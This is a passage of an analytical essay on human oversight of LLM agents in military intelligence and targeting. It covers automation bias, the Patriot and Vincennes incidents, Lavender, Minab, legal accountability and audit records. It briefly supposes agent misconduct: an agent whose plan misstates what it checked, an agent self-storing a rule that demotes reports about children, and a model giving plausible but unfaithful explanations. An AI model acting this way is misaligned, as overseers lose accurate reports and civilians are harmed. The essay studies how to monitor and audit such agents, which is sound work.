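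Better agents may also get less attention. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. For example, if an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors, 3% of cases remain wrong. If a better agent is wrong in 2% of cases, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches only 20% of the errors, 1.6% remain wrong. The headquarters is left with fewer errors, but the supervisor now catches only 0.4 per 100 cases instead of seven, and she offers much less protection if the agent suddenly gets worse.

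### How people oversee LLM agents

A supervisor of LLM agents, like a tester, has to judge the steps as well as the answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits and agreed a plan with the agent before a task, then reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never read its reasoning on their own initiative.

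When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often from indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. Some found that correcting the agent midway did not work, so they stopped it and started again. Reviewing the code was also harder because they had not written it, and after each correction they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else. Many therefore took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

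The same shortcut would be dangerous at the river. If the drone agent plans to check both crossings, loses contact with the southern drone and continues with only the northern one, a collection manager who reads only the plan will believe both were checked. She needs the flight log, and software other than the agent should write it.

These interviews from mid-2025 record how developers said they worked, not how many errors they caught. Developers also have an easier job than a watch officer, because they can run a program to see whether it works, while a watch officer has no equivalent way to test an estimate of the enemy's intent during the watch. Their habit of giving agents small tasks with results that a person can check separately would transfer well.

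### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and the units customarily favoured the automated settings.

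A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew little of the wider air picture. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

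The crew had the authority not to fire, but they had very little time and hardly any information from outside the battery, and they misjudged how reliable the classification was. Human approval added little protection under these conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy as one of its three case studies and recommends changes to training, design and procedures. Those changes suit this case better than blaming individual operators.

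People can also err by rejecting what a machine shows them. Kahn and colleagues say the combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. Admiral Crowe's review of the investigation contradicts this, but the system did record the climb that the crew reported as a descent. An order to trust the software contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but an order to trust people over software would have made the *Vincennes* crew's error more likely.

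### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found the system to be right about 90% of the time, and that after this check reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

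The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom its forces may attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that an attack would comply with international law. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

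If they are right, the main problem was a threshold that people chose, and more attentive reviewers would not have changed it. If the officers are right, 90% accuracy would mean about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000, and the review would have caught few of them. Checking that the target is a man catches an error if a woman is using a suspect's phone, but not if a civilian man is. Even a 20-minute review would add little if the reviewer saw only the data Lavender had used to select the name. Records of review times and rejection rates would help settle the dispute, but the Israeli military does not appear to have published any.

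### Davidovic's argument against LLM agents in fusion

Davidovic argues that for LLM agents which fuse data in lethal operations, better supervision will not solve the problem. Her argument has five steps:

1. International proposals for governing military AI call for human judgement in the use of force, although they disagree about its form and place.
2. At a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
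3. Fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why a force strikes one target and not another.
4. When LLM agents do this work, they take over initiative and interpretation. They decide when to seek more data or ask a person, interpret their own rules, divide the commander's goal into smaller goals, and change their approach as their memory grows.
5. Human judgement therefore has no real effect in this part of the kill chain, and using such agents there fails to meet the minimum.

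The third step seems sound, and the *Vincennes* and Minab cases support it. Whether the fourth holds depends on the agent's design. An agent that must query ten sources and can choose only the order has much less initiative than one that can stop after three.

The argument may also apply to more than LLM agents. Nobody exercises judgement while a Kalman filter merges two radar measurements, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes a captain's decision meaningless. Davidovic could answer that engineers chose the filter's rules, so their judgement still helps to explain the result. That answer works less well for a classifier that learned its behaviour from data. If trained classifiers can be acceptable in targeting, she needs to show that LLM agents remove much more human judgement than classifiers do. LLM agents can change plans and choose sources, which is a good reason to think they do, but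 the amount will vary between systems.

### Three ways to keep judgement in the process

One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise their judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent which sets its own smaller goals and learns from memory moves too far from its developers' intentions for those to explain a particular outcome. Her reply is convincing for an open choice, such as deciding which of five trucks carries a hostage, but less so for fixed limits. If a rule outside the model prevents any track from being identified as hostile without data from two kinds of sensor, the people who wrote the rule help to explain every case in which it blocks an identification.

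Another objection is that a person on the loop can watch the agent. Davidovic answers that no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so another AI system would have to watch the agent, and the person would supervise that system instead. The workload example supports her about individual decisions. But she also finds it hard to imagine any later review without agents, which is too pessimistic, because an officer can compare 30 randomly chosen tracks with the original recordings. This could show that the agent is unreliable before it contributes to many more wrong strikes, though it would not stop a particular one.

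The most common objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but they leave out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. Although the prosecutor signs the charge, the mistake happens because the police left out the video.

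A calculation shows how little a signature can add. Suppose an agent's identifications are wrong 10% of the time. An officer who sees only the evidence it selected approves 99% of the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones. Among approved identifications,

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

are still wrong. If an officer with an independent source approves 95% of the correct ones and only 30% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 3.4%. Both officers are in the loop, but only the officer with the independent source makes much difference.

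This supports Davidovic's criticism of nominal approval but not her conclusion that human judgement must be ineffective. The prosecutor could ask for more evidence, and the suspect's lawyer could produce the video. If an agent wrongly identifies a person, that person has no lawyer in the headquarters, so someone there has to look for the missing evidence.

Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human judgement as the main safeguard, developing better tests, making sure some of an agent's controls don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome. These measures make sense even for someone who rejects her argument.

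### How agents could improve judgement

Human judgement is imperfect without agents too, since analysts miss reports. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could, "in a perfect world", take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike would comply with the laws of war.

The experiment with German soldiers offers some support, since soldiers with the AI tool estimated the likelihood of claims more accurately. An agent could also look for contradictions that a stressed crew overlooks. On the *Vincennes*, a message such as "Spoken reports describe a descent, but the recorded altitude has risen for three minutes" would have given the captain a reason to doubt what he was hearing.

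Such an agent would add evidence against the current view without hiding anything. An agent that replaces twelve reports with one conclusion leaves the commander less to judge, even if the conclusion is usually right. People could use the time they save for harder questions, but their headquarters may give them more items to approve instead.

### Measuring whether supervision works

The easiest measure is the share of items that officers reject. A low share alone is ambiguous, because the agent may make few errors. But if officers rejected only two of 1,000 identifications and later checks show that about 50 were wrong, the officers caught at most two of those errors. Recording how long each approval takes also helps, since 40 approvals in ten minutes leave an average of 15 seconds for each. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by rejecting items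 at random.

Planted reports can show what a filter drops. To test the officers who review an agent's finished output, the staff can plant errors in it, for example by changing "possible bridging equipment" to "bridging equipment", and see whether the officers notice. If officers catch 60 of 100 such errors, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 69%. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, which also gives screeners more practice at spotting weapons, which they rarely see. A headquarters must remove each planted error as soon as the officer has decided, and should not plant any in a live engagement.

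Some planted errors should be detectable only by checking a source outside the agent's selection. If officers catch wrong dates but never a missing report, they need access to the archive and time to use it, because more training in careful reading won't help.

In an independent spot check, someone other than the agent picks an item at random, and an officer assesses it from the raw data before seeing the agent's answer. Three checks an hour, at ten minutes each, take 30 of the 180 minutes in the workload example, which leaves about 77 seconds for each of the other 117 items instead of 90. With one eight-hour shift a day, this gives 168 checks a week. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, about eight checks should involve an error, which is enough to notice a sharp decline in the agent's accuracy but not a small one.

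Finally, the staff should regularly work without the agent. For one watch a month, officers could build the picture of a sector by hand while the agent runs with its output hidden, then compare the two pictures. This practice maintains the skill they need to recognise a bad picture, and the comparison shows what the officers and the agent each missed. A cell of 20 people cannot do by hand everything that a much larger staff once did, so it may have to practise on a small area. If it cannot manage even that, switching off the agent would leave the commander with no usable picture, and an officer who knows this will hesitate to switch it off.

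## Who answers when something goes wrong

Sometimes every check on an agent will fail, and a strike will kill civilians. If the agent only handled information, several people made decisions after its mistake and before the strike, and an inquiry has to work out what each should have done differently.

### A school on the target list

Suppose a headquarters plans air strikes on 100 targets and has three days to prepare. The target database lists one building as a barracks, last confirmed four years ago. Six weeks ago, a patrol reported about 80 children entering it with school bags. The filtering agent gave this report a 0.6% chance of mattering, below its threshold of 1%, so nobody read it. A missile hits the building during lessons.

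| Person | Knew | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The record was four years old | Nobody had searched the archive for the address | Order a search or drop the target |
| Analyst | The agent hides most reports | The patrol's report, after a three-minute search | Mark the record as doubtful |
| Officer who set the threshold | One threshold applied to all reports | Reports about civilians get low scores | Set a lower threshold for buildings on the target list |
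| Tester | The agent showed 97 of 100 planted reports | None of the 100 mentioned a school or hospital | Plant such reports or limit the approval |
| Vendor | The model underrates reports without military words | How this headquarters would use it | Warn the customer or retrain the model |

The analyst was closest to the mistake, but she had only two minutes per target. The commander could have ordered a search for all 100 addresses, which would have taken five hours of work. The officer who set the threshold could have prevented the mistake with the least work. A 1% threshold may suit ordinary reports, but it is far too high for reports about buildings on a target list. A lower threshold for those buildings might have added 20 reports a day, which would have taken 40 minutes to read.

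Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the vendor had warned the tester in writing about the model's weakness and the tester had approved the model anyway, the tester would be much more responsible. The inquiry can start by questioning the owner named in the agent's mandate, but that person is not necessarily to blame.

### What the law settles

The main duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilian, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not military. Article 52 requires them to presume that a school is not serving a military purpose if there is doubt. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the duty to take feasible precautions is also part of customary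 law, which binds all states.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A five-hour search is almost certainly feasible during three days of preparation, but it might not be if a rocket launcher were about to fire from the same address.

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that states and individuals stay responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A state also answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It cannot avoid responsibility by blaming faulty software, because its own forces chose the software and carried out the strike.

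Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It probably does not apply to the school, because an honest misjudgement by a subordinate is not a war crime and a software agent cannot commit one. The commander answers for his own order instead, but a war crime requires more than carelessness, so he is more likely to face military discipline. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

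### What lawyers still dispute

One dispute is over what a commander should be treated as having known. When they joined the protocol, several states declared that they would judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The headquarters had the patrol's report in its own archive but had set up software that hid it. It seems right to treat the report as available, at least for a strike planned over three days, because otherwise a stricter filter would give the commander a better excuse.

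Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness, meaning consciously ignoring a serious risk, is enough for criminal liability. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The dispute matters most for a commander who sees that a record is old and approves the strike anyway. Lawyers have also not settled whether a state breaches the law at all when it makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target.

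Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the law would prohibit its use. The protocol does not define these terms, and a narrow reading would exclude software that only informs people, just as it would exclude a map. Klonowska (2022) argues in *Article 36* that reviews should include decision-support systems. Her view is more convincing for an agent that ranks targets than for one that sorts supply messages. But a single review before purchase would have missed the fault in the school case if the officer set the threshold afterwards.

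The vendor's liability depends mostly on national law and the contract. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some damage claims on three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have met them, and the maker must have warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A vendor that hid the model's weakness would fail the last condition. It is less clear how the first applies to a trained model, because nobody specifies its behaviour precisely.

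### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can be responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in service changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator meets this condition. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers cannot foresee such a weapon's choices, the commander does not control them, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

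The school case has no such gap, because a commander chose the target and an officer chose the threshold. One could arise if an LLM agent, months after its tests, stored a note that "patrol reports about children can wait" and applied it. Nobody would have chosen that rule, but somebody would have decided to let the agent act on its own notes without anyone reading them.

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke divides responsibility among the people who design, authorise and deploy a system, because each helps to determine what it can do. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reason from engineering, where society sets a tolerable level of risk and those who fail to meet that standard are to blame. If everyone met it, an accident may be nobody's fault, as when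 a sound bridge collapses in an exceptional storm. But nobody has published a tolerable rate at which a military filter may lose reports about schools, so people cannot yet defend themselves by saying that they met the standard.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, despite having had little control. At the headquarters, that person would be the analyst. Her name is on the target file, and she could have found the report, but only with more time than she was given. Dividing responsibility can also go wrong, because five people who each hold a small share may all escape consequences.

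### Agents as subordinates

Many officers would say that the commander answers for everything a unit does, including what its agents do. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) defends a version of this view. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. A commander can delegate tasks to an agent, but the agent cannot answer for them because it has no career to lose and no guilty mind. The commander therefore has to take on the responsibility that the agent cannot bear, so that nobody can "hide behind what their agents did".

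Under the conditions Nichols sets, each trial unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the models. Commanders would qualify their agents on real tasks and control the models themselves, and for now the agents would do no work involving lethal force. He bases some of the proposal on agents he runs at home to find cheap computer hardware, and he acknowledges that this experience does not carry over to combat.

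An advantage of this view is that investigators always know who has to explain what happened. However, making the commander answerable does not show that he could have prevented the strike. If he cannot change the threshold, inspect the model or delay its use, he is a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure he could not control, just as someone of lower rank would be. The comparison with subordinates also fails when one flaw affects many units. A thousand commanders may use copies of the same model, as Nichols notes, and it would be odd to blame all of them for a fault that only the vendor could have found. Commanders should answer for decisions within their power, including the decision to use an agent they could not check.

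### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets.

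As Nichols points out, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. An agent that filters reports or schedules drones for a headquarters therefore seems to fall outside it. Fusion software would fall under the directive if it were part of an air-defence battery. Whether the directive applies thus depends on what system the software belongs to, not on how much the software influences the choice of target.

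In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. By that definition, the agents Nichols calls subordinates are not part of the chain. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the Washington Post reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September.

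The memorandum says little about who answers for a wrong target. Its accountability section makes commanders at every level responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing malfunctions, but no published provision uses the term. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a policy that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. That arrangement makes the military's own inquiries more important.

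AI projects outside the directive are still covered by the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they do not have the force of a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO survey of officials from ten projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, and four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, if officials do not know who will monitor an agent, it will be hard to establish afterward who should have noticed that its performance was getting worse.

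### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. An agent that only discards a report falls outside this definition because it neither selects nor engages targets. Prompt Media likewise distinguishes software that helps identify targets, such as Israel's Lavender, from weapons that can attack on their own.

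On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts settled on elements for a possible agreement. According to the Washington Post's sources, relayed by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats got important passages removed on the last day. Those passages had required systems to be predictable and reliable, and people to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Even the original text might not have helped in the school case, because people chose that target and were free to check it.

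The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the morning of the 21st. More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but decisions require consensus. Russia obstructed stricter rules and the United States did not support binding ones, according to Guardian reporting relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to start treaty negotiations immediately.

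The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have a wider scope, which includes decision support. They began in The Hague in 2023, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which also states that responsibility can never pass to machines. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Davidovic's objection to LLM agents in fusion is based on the need for human judgement, which both the Geneva and REAIM processes call for, but neither process has produced an enforceable rule for agents that only provide information.

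### The strike on the school at Minab

The American strike on the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 resembles the invented case in several ways. The physical evidence is fairly clear. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. Satellite images show that the school had a fence and its own entrance by 2016 or 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. The death toll is less certain. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media report that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died.

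Accounts of what happened inside the US military come mostly from anonymous officials. The analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the targeting database, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that people reviewed the building again in later years without updating it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images unless the officials' images were older or much less clear.

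CNN reported a different warning in July. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting system had marked some Iranian records as outdated, and senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike. Officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. Both accounts can be true, because the system could mark a record as outdated without noting that the site had changed. A missing note points mainly to badly connected databases, but commanders who overrode a visible warning would find it much harder to claim that they did everything feasible.

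Staff cuts also affected what could be done on the day. Central Command had cut its civilian-protection team from ten people to one before refilling some posts, according to the same ProPublica article. A commander cannot use staff who have already been cut, but whoever cut the posts could have foreseen that fewer people would check targets.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd. It classed the Minab strike as an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States denies the claims. The published accounts do not show whether outdated data or software contributed to the Lamerd strike.

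The software's part at Minab is also unclear. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. It had helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more of a system than the contract promises. The division of responsibility may protect Palantir legally, but it does not settle whether the company knew what users expected or could have corrected them. The public also does not know whether the school's own record was marked "outdated", who saw it, or whether a language model helped to select or rank the target.

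The Pentagon's report might answer some of these questions. The inquiry began in March with interviews of service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft law would require the Pentagon to give the report to a House committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not start while it does so.

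### Records an inquiry needs

Without records, an inquiry has to rely on people who have reason to protect themselves. For the invented school case, it would need the following:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with times and sources | When the patrol's report arrived |
| Discarded items, with scores | That the agent gave it 0.6% and hid it |
| Versions and settings | Which model ran, which threshold applied and who set it |
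| Copies of the agent's memory | Whether a stored note lowered the score |
| Tool calls | Whether the agent ever searched for the address |
| Approvals, including the screen and the time spent | Whether the commander saw the age of the record |
| Test results and vendor warnings | What the tester and vendor knew |

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September already requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help trace a fault in AI-written software, but they do not cover what an agent reads or discards during an operation. Nichols proposes that his trial units record model versions, mission orders, agents' tasks and human interventions. His list omits the items that agents discard, which matter most when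 a filter is at fault.

Saving storage is a weak reason to delete text reports. At two kilobytes each, 100,000 reports a day take up about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Video is harder to store, since one drone filming around the clock at five megabits per second produces about 20 terabytes a year. A headquarters could delete the clips that an agent didn't use sooner than those it did, but it would then lose footage that the agent should have used. It should keep everything from the area of a strike that may have killed civilians.

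With complete records, investigators can also rerun the same version of the agent with the same inputs and memory, say, 100 times. If it drops the patrol's report in 90 runs, a test with a similar report would probably have revealed the fault. If it drops the report in only two, the tester has a much better defence. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer.

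Copying the agent's memory is urgent because the agent may overwrite the note that caused the error if it keeps working. Software outside the agent should save a copy at regular intervals and stop all deletion as soon as someone reports possible civilian deaths. Neither the unit nor the vendor should hold the only copy, since either may be at fault.
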